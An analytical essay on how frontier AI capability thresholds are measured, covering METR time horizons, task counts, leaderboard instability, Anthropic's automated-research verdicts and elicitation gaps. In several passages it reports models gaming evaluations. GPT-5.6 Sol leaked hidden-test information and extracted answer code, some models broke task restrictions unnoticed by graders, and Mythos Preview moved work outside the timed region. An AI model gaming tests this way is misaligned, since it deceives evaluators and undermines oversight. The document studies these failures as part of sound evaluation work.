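METR's March note plots the alternative curves for 20 models separately and doesn't state whether any models changed rank, but it does show that the measurement choices affect models unequally. Without the public tasks, most models' horizons change by 5–10%, compared with 40% for Opus 4.6. A model with an 8-hour horizon on both the full suite and the private tasks would rank below Opus 4.6 on the full suite and above it on the private tasks. In the error model, these unequal changes count as own error.

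Nguyen and Fithian give better evidence about order. They refitted METR's results for 26 models and estimated the relationship between difficulty and human time from the data, instead of assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is scarcely harder for a model than one that takes 5. A jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

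The new curve substantially changed the horizons of six models that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new values fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. This can happen because the intervals account for variation in which tasks were sampled, but not for error in the shape of the curve. The two methods could have given different verdicts on whether a model crossed a 10-minute threshold, and neither method's results alone would have shown the disagreement.

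Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, these abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons, with an $R^2$ of 0.996. Their method converts ability to time using the same increasing function for every model, so the conversion moved the horizons but kept the models in order of ability.

Models with similar horizons can still swap ranks when $R^2$ is 0.996, because the typical discrepancy is about 6% of the standard deviation across models. If that standard deviation is three doublings, the discrepancy is about a fifth of a doubling, or 14%. Two models whose horizons differ by 10% could easily come out in either order, but two that differ by a factor of four could not.

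A separate reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found the same contrast between absolute levels and comparisons. It accounted for uncertainty in the human times, including tasks that some people failed. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Multiplying every human time by the same factor changes neither the order of the models nor the doubling time.

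ErnestScribbler also found that counting people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, whereas most of the changes METR tried lower them, so the corrections don't all lead to a stricter verdict on recent models. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that this analysis couldn't test and that could alter the trend. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short relative to the rest, and the error would grow with task length.

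Rankings by time horizon also depend on how reliable a model has to be. METR's figures imply that Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a small fraction of its 50% horizon, because its curve is shallow. A hypothetical rival with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a steeper slope of $\beta=1$ would have an 80% horizon of 2 hours, so it would rank below Opus 4.6 at 50% reliability and above it at 80%. If all models are fitted with the same slope, their curves can't cross and the order is the same at every level of reliability. METR's cross-validation favours the single-slope fit, so some apparent crossings may just be noise in the estimated slopes.

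METR's published intervals are a poor guide to whether one model is better than another. METR draws the imaginary task suites separately for each model, so each interval includes the luck of getting easy or hard tasks, even though the models took the same suite and shared most of that luck. Two intervals can therefore overlap a great deal even when it is fairly certain which model is better. To test the order, METR would have to use the same imaginary suite for both models each time and record how often each came out ahead. Epoch AI changed the method behind its capability index partly for this reason. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a version that lets users compare two models directly.

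### How many tasks does a verdict need?

Suppose a threshold says that a model must pass 50% of tasks of a certain kind, and a model's true pass rate is 60%. Evaluators want an 80% chance of detecting that it is above the line, while accepting the usual 5% risk of announcing a difference when the model is really on the line. The number of independent tasks they need is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

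where $p_0$ is the line, $p_1$ is the true pass rate, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. With $p_0=0.5$ and $p_1=0.6$, the answer is 194.

| True pass rate | Tasks needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 51% | about 19,600 |

Halving the distance between a model's true score and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed to tell which side the model is on. If the true score is exactly on the threshold, no number of tasks is enough. The measured score is equally likely to fall above or below it whether the test has 50 tasks or 50,000, so a yes-or-no verdict is left to chance.

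METR's suite has more than 194 tasks, but they range in length from a second to more than 20 hours, and a verdict on whether a model has crossed an 8-hour line depends mainly on the tasks near 8 hours. The fitted curve also uses some information from the other tasks, so its shape strongly affects the verdict. Models also tend to pass or fail tasks in the same family together. Even if each of the 80 or so families had one task of the right length, a model's pass rate would have to be about 65% before those 80 tasks could distinguish it from 50%.

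Running the same tasks more often adds limited information because a model's attempts at a task often all have the same outcome. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks near that length (90 minutes to 3 hours), it always succeeded at about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, six attempts at every task would reduce the number of tasks needed from 194 to about 140, and unlimited attempts would reduce it only to about 130. Across the whole data set, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent.

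So evaluators need new tasks, and long tasks require a lot of skilled work. METR typically has about four people attempt each one. With four people per task, 194 one-hour tasks take 776 hours, while 194 forty-hour tasks take about 31,000 hours, or more than 15 years of one person's full-time work.

### Why newer models are harder to measure

By May 2026, METR was warning that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the update, based on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continue to improve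 exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

Longer tasks rely more on estimated human times, which METR had already found to be noisier than measured ones. The curve relating difficulty to human time is also less certain for these tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty need not, in principle, keep rising steadily with human time beyond the present range. The curve could flatten again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, and a small improvement in ability could then add many hours to a model's horizon. A threshold of, say, 100 hours would therefore mean something different depending on whether the curve is flat or steep there.

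Open-ended tasks add another difficulty because a program can't mark them. In one of METR's new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. If success on the first task means producing one useful evaluation, every model that tried gets zero, so the task can't rank them. It does support the verdict that these models couldn't yet do this research work under METR's conditions. Ranking is usually easier than reaching a verdict, but a very hard test can leave evaluators sure that every model is below a threshold and unable to tell which is closest to it.

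The gap between coding and judgement also limits what a ranking can add to a verdict about automated research. A model can score far above other models on tasks that a program can check without getting any better at choosing good research directions. According to Newsroom America, the central question about the new results is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

### Unstable leaderboards

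The case for rankings is weaker when the models are close together, as they usually are at the top of a leaderboard. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) tests whether removing a very small share of the votes on head-to-head voting sites such as Chatbot Arena changes which models rank highest. Trying every combination of votes would take far too long, so the researchers developed an approximation that finds the most influential ones. They report that removing so few votes did change the top-ranked models on most of the popular ranking platforms they examined.

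This is a severe test because it removes the votes whose loss changes the ranking most. If two models are 5 rating points apart on the usual scale, the better one wins 50.7% of direct votes, or about 5,072 out of 10,000, and the other gets 4,928. Removing 145 of the leader's votes, or 1.5% of the total, reverses their order. Removing 145 votes at random would take roughly equal numbers from each side and change almost nothing. However, a lead this small could also be due to chance. By the standard used above, it would take about 38,000 direct votes to establish a 5-point lead, compared with 98 for a 100-point lead.

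Selective submission can produce errors much larger than 5 points. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how Chatbot Arena let a small group of developers test several versions of a model privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

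Some of that gain could be genuine, since a developer that tries ten versions may well find one that people prefer. To check, the researchers submitted several versions of their own to the live site. They found that a developer could gain an advantage even when the versions were identical or nearly identical, and with identical versions the advantage can only come from luck. More votes for each version would shrink the part of the gain due to luck. The bias helps only developers who get many tries, so it doesn't cancel out when readers compare a favoured developer's model with anyone else's.

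The software around a model can also change its position. METR chooses a scaffold for each model based on trials with a small set of practice tasks, from options including its own simple scaffolds and commercial ones such as Claude Code and Codex. This gives each model a fair chance to perform well, but it means METR compares combinations of model and scaffold. When METR (2026) introduced a larger suite and new testing infrastructure in January, many models' horizons changed, generally within their earlier intervals, and the trend over time changed slightly.

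An error that affects one model more than others can badly distort a comparison between them. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some attempts, the model included code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. METR also believes the wording of the scaffold's prompts can influence how often a model cheats.

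Evaluators could count an attempt in which the model cheats as a failure, because the model broke the rules, or as a success, because finding the hidden answer shows some capability. This choice changes GPT-5.6 Sol's score a lot but barely changes the score of a model that seldom cheats, so it can change both which of the two ranks higher and whether GPT-5.6 Sol is judged to have crossed the threshold.

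### When is it as hard to order two models as to judge one?

If two models have true pass rates of 50% and 60%, and each takes its own set of tasks, evaluators need about 390 tasks per model to tell which is better. By the same standard, they needed 194 for a verdict on the 60% model. If both models take the same tasks, the number depends on how strongly their results are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, evaluators need about 198 tasks, almost the same as for the verdict. At 0.7, they need about 121.

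Ranking two close models is therefore about as hard as judging whether a model near the threshold has crossed it, when the models' results are moderately correlated and everyone agrees where the threshold is. Ranking is harder when the models have different strengths, use different scaffolds or cheat at different rates. Disagreement about the threshold makes only the verdict harder, as it did for Alder and Birch.

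Time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original time-horizon paper, as METR noted in January 2026. At that pace, two models released a month apart on the trend differ by about 22%, and the 40% fall in Opus 4.6's horizon when the public tasks are removed is equivalent to about two and a half months of progress. Measurement choices of this size can reorder models that different developers release within a few months of each other. Models released a year apart on the trend differ by a factor of about eleven, and no change METR tried in March was nearly large enough to reverse their order.

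## What happens when the tests for a threshold run out?

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for automated research, then called AI R&D-4, which required a model to be able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Anthropic had built tests to show when a model fell short of the threshold, and Opus 4.6 passed most of them. The company still concluded that the model had not crossed it, relying mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

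### From a job to a set of tests

An entry-level researcher's job goes on for months and changes along the way, so nobody can run it as a test. Anthropic instead gave its models pieces of research work that a program could mark. One suite had six machine-learning problems. In the first example, the model speeds up code that trains a small language model. In another, it writes a compiler to translate an unfamiliar programming language into instructions a computer can run. Anthropic set pass marks and estimated how long a person would need to reach them. It estimated four to eight hours for a fourfold speed-up in training, and 40 hours for a compiler that passed 90% of the harder test cases.

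A second suite used scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. Anthropic combined the results into one score and set a cutoff of 0.6. Anthropic could be confident that a model scoring below the cutoff was unable to replace a researcher, but a higher score would only call for "closer scrutiny".

These tests could show that a model was below the threshold but not that it had crossed it, because they covered only part of the job. Anthropic stressed that the threshold required "robust, long-horizon competence", which means more than completing most of an entry-level researcher's short tasks.

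A hypothetical case shows how much evidence evaluators lose when such a test saturates. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a new model can do the job. A model that can do it passes the test 99% of the time, and a model that can't passes 30% of the time. If the new model fails, the chance drops to about 0.2%, low enough to rule the capability out convincingly. If it passes, the chance rises to about 27%. A few releases later, models have improved so much that even those that can't do the job pass 98% of the time. A pass now leaves the chance almost unchanged, at about 10%.

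Anthropic judged that the first suite was saturated or close to it and announced that it would stop using it. Opus 4.6 made the training code 34 times faster, when four times faster was enough to pass. It missed some pass marks, including the one for the compiler, where it passed 66% of the harder cases. On the second suite, Opus 4.6 scored 0.612, just above the pass mark, and Opus 4.5 had already scored 0.604.

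The tests also disagreed about how far the model had got. Anthropic had a lower level, which it called a checkpoint, for models that could do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. The pass mark for its checkpoint test was half of 45 difficult programming problems, and Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average, just short of the 22.5 it needed. So the model cleared most of the marks for the higher level while narrowly missing the one for the lower level. (Anthropic had already met the checkpoint's requirements, so the miss changed nothing.)

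### Sixteen members of staff

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6, given better scaffolding and tools, was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven people thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already fill that role.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed to conflict with their view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It summed up the result as 0 of 16.

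Besides that count, Anthropic cited staff reports that the model lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of context in large codebases. It also cited records of internal use in which the model failed many real research tasks that an entry-level human would have found straightforward. Some evidence went against Anthropic's case. With some human guidance, the model sometimes finished a week-long entry-level task in less than a day, and an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's best score on a kernel-optimisation test.

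The company called its case that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold more tenuous than for any previous model. It placed the model in a "gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult" and expected that models in the near future could well cross the threshold. It also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which the policy would have required if Opus 4.6 had crossed, so that compliance would not depend on a subjective judgement.

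Sixteen answers are too few for a precise estimate. If the respondents were a random sample of technical staff, 5 out of 16 would be compatible with 11% to 59% of the staff holding that view, and 0 out of 16 with up to 21%. But the sample wasn't random. Anthropic's earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of the models, because people who rarely use a model have little basis for an opinion. This one deliberately brought in people from general research channels and infrastructure roles, because heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate. The new group estimated smaller productivity gains from the model than earlier respondents had, so the choice of respondents probably affected the answer.

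Anthropic also had not set in advance how many positive answers would count as a crossing. It expected a model over the threshold to get "many", across most or all of its research areas.

### METR's review

Anthropic used the same survey in its February 2026 risk report to support the conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's outside assessment, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found the evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion.

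METR's most serious objection to the survey was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who saw no chance at all and someone who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box. Sixteen people who all put the chance at 40% would have produced a unanimous "unlikely", but few people would say that a 40% chance means crossing the threshold has been ruled out. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write down any percentage.

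The follow-ups were a smaller concern. METR thought that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them strongly, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, the follow-ups could only make the results more reassuring, because Anthropic contacted only the five people who had given a worrying answer. If those five had misread the question or changed their minds on reflection, some of the eleven who gave a reassuring answer might have done the same.

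One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. A more accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one did not answer. METR removed the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

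METR also criticised the survey's framing. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and was described to staff as a main input to ruling the threshold in or out. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". After running its own randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers, METR doubted that people judge such effects accurately, especially when asked how much more a model could do with better tools.

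METR also raised an objection that even a perfect survey would not have answered. Anthropic argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR replied that models could speed up AI progress enormously without full automation, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to full automation but marked itself "uncertain" on whether that was enough to call the risk low.

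METR accepted the overall conclusion because of evidence from outside the risk report. Its own evaluations suggested that the model could not do the research, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Anthropic also gave METR more material privately, including examples of the model's mistakes, which helped but was not enough. Without the outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

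Months of public use are good evidence, but a developer can't have them when it decides whether to release a model. METR was judging in April, and Anthropic had been judging in February. A correct verdict reached on thin evidence also says little about whether the same procedure would catch the first model that does cross. (The review itself had limits: Anthropic held a general right to veto its publication, though it made no redactions.)

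### A new threshold and a new measure

Because Anthropic had rewritten its policy, it did not settle the question of the entry-level researcher for its next frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview. It had replaced AI R&D-4 with a sabotage threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act with some independence and subterfuge. Anthropic called this threshold "similar in spirit" to the old one, but revised to fit the threat better. It believed that several of its past models would meet the new threshold and accepted that Mythos Preview did. Opus 4.6, which narrowly missed the old threshold, may well meet the new one even though the model has not changed.

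Anthropic set a separate, much higher threshold for automated research. A model could meet it by replacing the whole research staff or by dramatically accelerating AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The old policy also had an acceleration threshold, AI R&D-5, but Anthropic had not yet worked out its safeguards in detail. Raising the threshold from one junior researcher to the entire research staff made it easier to judge whether a model had crossed it, because models were much further from it. A company that uses a model every day can see that the model can't replace its senior researchers, even if it can't tell whether the model could do a junior researcher's job.

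Anthropic said it made the change because it was concerned about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. It wanted the threshold to trigger early in such a loop. It also wanted to count only the acceleration that AI causes, which fits the threat better but is harder to measure.

To test for the doubling, Anthropic tracked its models' scores over time on the AECI, its capability index. It fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the recent ones, then divided the recent slope by the earlier one. Anthropic reasoned that if progress as a whole had not accelerated, AI could not have accelerated it, so a ratio near 1 would rule the threshold out.

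On its first use, this test didn't rule anything out. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which model marked the break between the two lines. The error bars for Mythos Preview were large because most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy for it, which was also the problem with the tests this measure replaced.

Anthropic still judged that the threshold had not been met, for reasons outside the index. It interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, who said that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly, though the company could not publish the details. It also noted that the slope reflected help from earlier models and that Mythos Preview's own contribution to its successors had yet to appear. Any threshold that depends on the pace of progress has this problem, because a model's contribution can be measured only after people have used it to build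 something. Anthropic also investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions, and found the contributions smaller than they first seemed. It conceded that checking only the positive claims could bias the picture, the same asymmetry as in the February survey.

Its remaining argument was quantitative. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Progress also depends on computing power, so Anthropic argued that this would speed up research by less than a factor of two, and that a doubling would require roughly ten times as much uplift. If the pace of progress $P$ rises as a fixed power of productivity $U$,

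$$P=U^{\varepsilon}$$

then a doubling at 40 times the productivity implies that $\varepsilon$ is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain in productivity speeds up progress by only about 30%. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.5, the same fourfold gain would double the pace and meet the threshold. The verdict therefore depends heavily on a number that is hard to estimate, and the fourfold figure comes from staff's impressions of their own work, which METR had warned against trusting.

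Anthropic repeated the survey for Mythos Preview with 18 people, without any follow-up conversations. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. At most 5 out of 18, or 28%, therefore favored the model, compared with 5 out of 16, or 31%, in the first answers about Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was much more capable, so a survey of this size evidently can't even rank the two models. The small drop isn't meaningful with so few people, and the groups and the wording also differed somewhat.

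The verdict rested mainly on a judgement by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, drawn from conversations with staff and observation of their work. Anthropic admitted that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible", because the model did so well on any task defined clearly enough to serve as a test. It published some of the model's failures instead. In one, the user found four factual errors in a tutorial the model wrote, some of them after asking for a fact-check. In another, the model ran about 160 further experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement. These examples show that the model had weaknesses a good researcher would not have, but not how common the weaknesses were or how much they would slow down research. Anthropic was less confident in this verdict than in its verdict on any earlier model.

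Later verdicts followed this pattern. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold because it was not close to substituting for the company's research staff. In November, the company reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2, although the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### How precise are the thresholds?

More precise wording would have helped with some of these verdicts. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, CB-2, covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Anthropic recognised that, on a very literal reading, many models already did this because they made such teams generally more productive. It chose a narrower reading that required help resembling continuous access to a world-leading expert, and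 expected to revise the text to match. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on updated thresholds for both novel weapons and automated AI research.

Outside assessors rate developers poorly on this kind of precision. Stelling and colleagues, for example, marked them down for leaving words like "severe" undefined. Mowshowitz called Anthropic's borderline assessments "a function of vibes", though he thought they usually led to good decisions. METR found Anthropic's account of its February evidence clear enough once corrected, but objected to what Anthropic inferred from that evidence.

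A more precise definition doesn't necessarily make a verdict easier. "Double the earlier rate of progress" is far more precise than "significantly help", but Anthropic's measurements for Mythos Preview ranged from just under double that rate to more than four times it.

### Putting the same models in order

The tests that could no longer rule out the threshold were still useful for comparing models. The table shows Anthropic's published results for three models on five of its research tests. Lower is better for forecasting error, and higher is better for the rest.

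| Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up in language-model training | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× | 4× |
| Controlling a four-legged robot | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 |
| Compiler, harder cases passed | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% |
| Forecasting error | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | 5.3 |
| Second research suite | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.650 | 0.6 |

Mythos Preview comes first in every row. All three models far exceed the pass mark for training speed, so that test can't show whether any of them could replace a researcher. It can still rank them, because a speed-up has no maximum score. The two Opus models are harder to order. Opus 4.5 did better on the compiler, on forecasting, and on kernel optimisation with the standard scaffold, while Opus 4.6 did better on the other three tests. Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 to be an upgrade in almost all cases, but these six tests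 alone wouldn't establish that.

Saturation can also ruin rankings when a test has a maximum score. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, when it had 30 attempts at each. Mythos Preview then solved every challenge Anthropic gave it on every attempt, so no later model can score higher on them. Anthropic could still compare the two on CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known flaws in real software, where Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Evaluators can restore a ranking just by finding harder problems of a relevant kind. Ruling out that a model has crossed a threshold is more difficult, because they need problems that any model over the threshold could solve, which requires knowing what the dangerous ability consists of.

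Anthropic used a test of unusual biological knowledge as a weak sign of whether models were improving, but not as strong evidence that a model was below the threshold, because it could not say what score would indicate danger. Opus 4.6 scored 60% on the test and Opus 4.5 scored 52%, while biologists with PhDs scored 14% on a subset of the questions.

Some verdicts now follow directly from a ranking. Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed the research threshold because it was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This reasoning is quick and convincing, provided the verdict on the earlier model was right, but it doesn't work for a model that outperforms all earlier ones. METR placed Mythos 5.2 clearly above Fable 5.1, mainly because of one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and information from Anthropic, but it couldn't tell from the task or the lead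 how far Mythos 5.2 was from automating research.

The same problem arose in biology in November. Anthropic asked teams of experts to work on difficult scientific scenarios with Mythos 5.2, and graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic judged that the model was below CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed but asked what number would have changed that judgment.

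## How far above its test score can a model's ability lie?

Even if Anthropic had named such a number in advance, a model's score would still depend on the tools, computing budget and number of attempts that evaluators gave it. The same model might have scored higher in a better set-up. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model showed in a test and what it could do with better elicitation.

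The measured gap between a model's test score and its ability varies widely. On one set of medical questions, a computing budget about 600 times larger raised models' scores by a third of a percentage point. On a set of hacking tasks, a budget 20 times larger raised the leading models' time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Such experiments measure the gap in particular cases, but not how large it could be with methods nobody has tried.

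### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability, since a model that breaks into a test server without cheating can break into that server. To rule out a capability, evaluators need an upper bound, and a model's failures provide one only for the conditions tested.

Suppose a model fails a task $n$ times in a row. If the attempts are independent and the model's true success rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The highest success rate that would still produce so many failures at least 5% of the time is

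$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

After 30 failures, this limit is 9.5%. At that success rate, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. After 300 failures the limit drops to 1%, but it still holds only for the same prompt, tools and budget, so evaluators who then give the model a debugger have to start counting again.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do so given some reasonable prompt, one that doesn't supply the skill. For translating French words, telling the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not.

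This definition leaves out further training, which an attacker with a copy of the model could also use. A threshold that includes it needs some limit on the attacker's resources. Without one, evaluators could hardly ever rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, because a well-funded group could teach the model many skills it lacks with enough training.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the 300-fold line

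In one of Anthropic's research tasks, a model must speed up a kernel, a small program that does one heavily used calculation. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 made the kernel up to 190 times faster with the company's standard scaffold (the software around the model) and 427 times faster with an experimental one.

Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 8 hours to reach a 200-fold speed-up and about 40 hours to reach 300-fold. By that estimate, the same model fell just short of 8 hours of expert work with one scaffold and exceeded 40 hours with the other. A moderate change in score on this task can therefore mean a large change in apparent ability.

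The 300-fold line was only an estimate of human effort. Anthropic had set the pass mark at 100-fold, and Opus 4.6's average result was above that, so the experimental scaffold didn't change the outcome of the test. But Anthropic took the jump as a sign that current tools, more than the model's own limits, were holding back some of its ability.

The choice of scaffold also affects the ranking, as the best results that Anthropic published for three models show.

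| Model | Scaffold | Best speed-up | Side of the 300-fold line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Standard | 190× | Below |
| Opus 4.5 | Standard | 252× | Below |
| Mythos Preview | Standard | 399× | Above |
| Opus 4.6 | Experimental | 427× | Above |

Opus 4.6 comes last of the three with the standard scaffold and first with the experimental one. The second comparison is unfair because the other two models might also have improved with the experimental scaffold. Luck may also explain some of the differences, because Anthropic ran each test 30 times and a best result varies more than an average.

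Pushing a model harder can also make its score too high. The system card for Opus 4.5 describes a scaffold that kept encouraging the model to consider whether it could do more. In two versions of the kernel task that restricted the permitted methods, this encouragement often led models to break the restrictions in ways the grader didn't catch. Anthropic stopped relying on those versions, and the version in the table has no such restrictions. In the test on training a language model, Mythos Preview moved the work outside the part of the program that the grader timed. Anthropic excluded such runs, but when evaluators miss them, the score can't be treated as a lower bound on ability.

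### Scaffolds, tools and further training

The gap was already large before today's agents existed. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed ways of improving a model after its initial training, such as teaching it to use a web browser or having it write many answers and choosing the best. To put the improvements on one scale, they calculated a compute-equivalent gain:

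$$\text{gain}=\frac{C'}{C}$$

Here $C$ is the computing power used to train the original model, and $C'$ is the amount needed to train a model that matches the improved one without using the technique. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on selected examples, typically took less than 1% of the computing power used for the original training.

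In one case, a model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second version of it, trained to recognise correct solutions, picked the best. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion that had taken about 26 times as much computing power to train. The method made answering a question about 200 times as expensive. GPT-3.5 with an agent scaffold also outscored GPT-4 with basic prompts on a set of programming problems, but it cost about 80 times as much as usual to run.

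Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. One estimate was above a million, but they thought the method behind it was giving implausible results. Papers that introduce a technique also tend to test it where it works well. Many of these techniques are now standard, so nobody can simply multiply a current model's ability by 5 or 20. Davidson and colleagues also left open how much the techniques add when combined.

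More recent evidence about scaffolds is patchy. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites 2024 work by METR in which elicitation methods made much more difference than model versions on certain tasks where models act over many steps. Anthropic surveyed 18 of its staff who used Opus 4.5 heavily, and most said they would rather lose that model than Claude Code, the scaffold they used it with. They could presumably have kept using an older model in Claude Code, so in effect they valued the scaffold more than the latest improvement in the model.

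Better tools sometimes improve a model's score very little. In one trial, biologists used Mythos Preview to write plans for a difficult laboratory procedure, and graders checked each plan for 18 possible errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. The plans averaged 4.3 of these errors. Anthropic also had the model write five plans by itself with more tools, to find out whether the people were holding it back, and these averaged 4.0. An average below 1.8 would have counted as a notable capability, and none of the five plans had fewer than three errors. Five plans is a small sample, but the added tools clearly did not bring the model close to that threshold.

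Ordinary mistakes can also widen the gap. Anthropic found that a bug had limited some models to 200,000 tokens of working memory, although they could use a million. (A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of one.) But when Anthropic repeated the tests for Opus 4.6, the published scores barely changed.

### Computing budget

The best recent measurements of the gap come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with the same simple scaffold, letting them use far more tokens than usual and submit answers repeatedly. The table shows how much the average score rose from the usual token budget to the larger one. Where usual budgets vary, the table uses the highest as the baseline.

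| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

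The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gain on TerminalBench was small partly because the budget increase was small, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit.

Feedback made a large difference on some tasks. In half of the runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct and let it try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Someone breaking into a server gets this kind of feedback immediately, because an attempt either works or fails, while someone growing a virus may wait weeks for it. Other things being equal, the allowance for ability above the test score should therefore be larger for hacking than for biology.

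In the runs without feedback, the researchers gave a model credit if any of its answers was correct. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the success rate on most benchmarks. Crediting any correct answer helps show what a model can produce, but it overstates what a user would get without a way to tell which answer is right.

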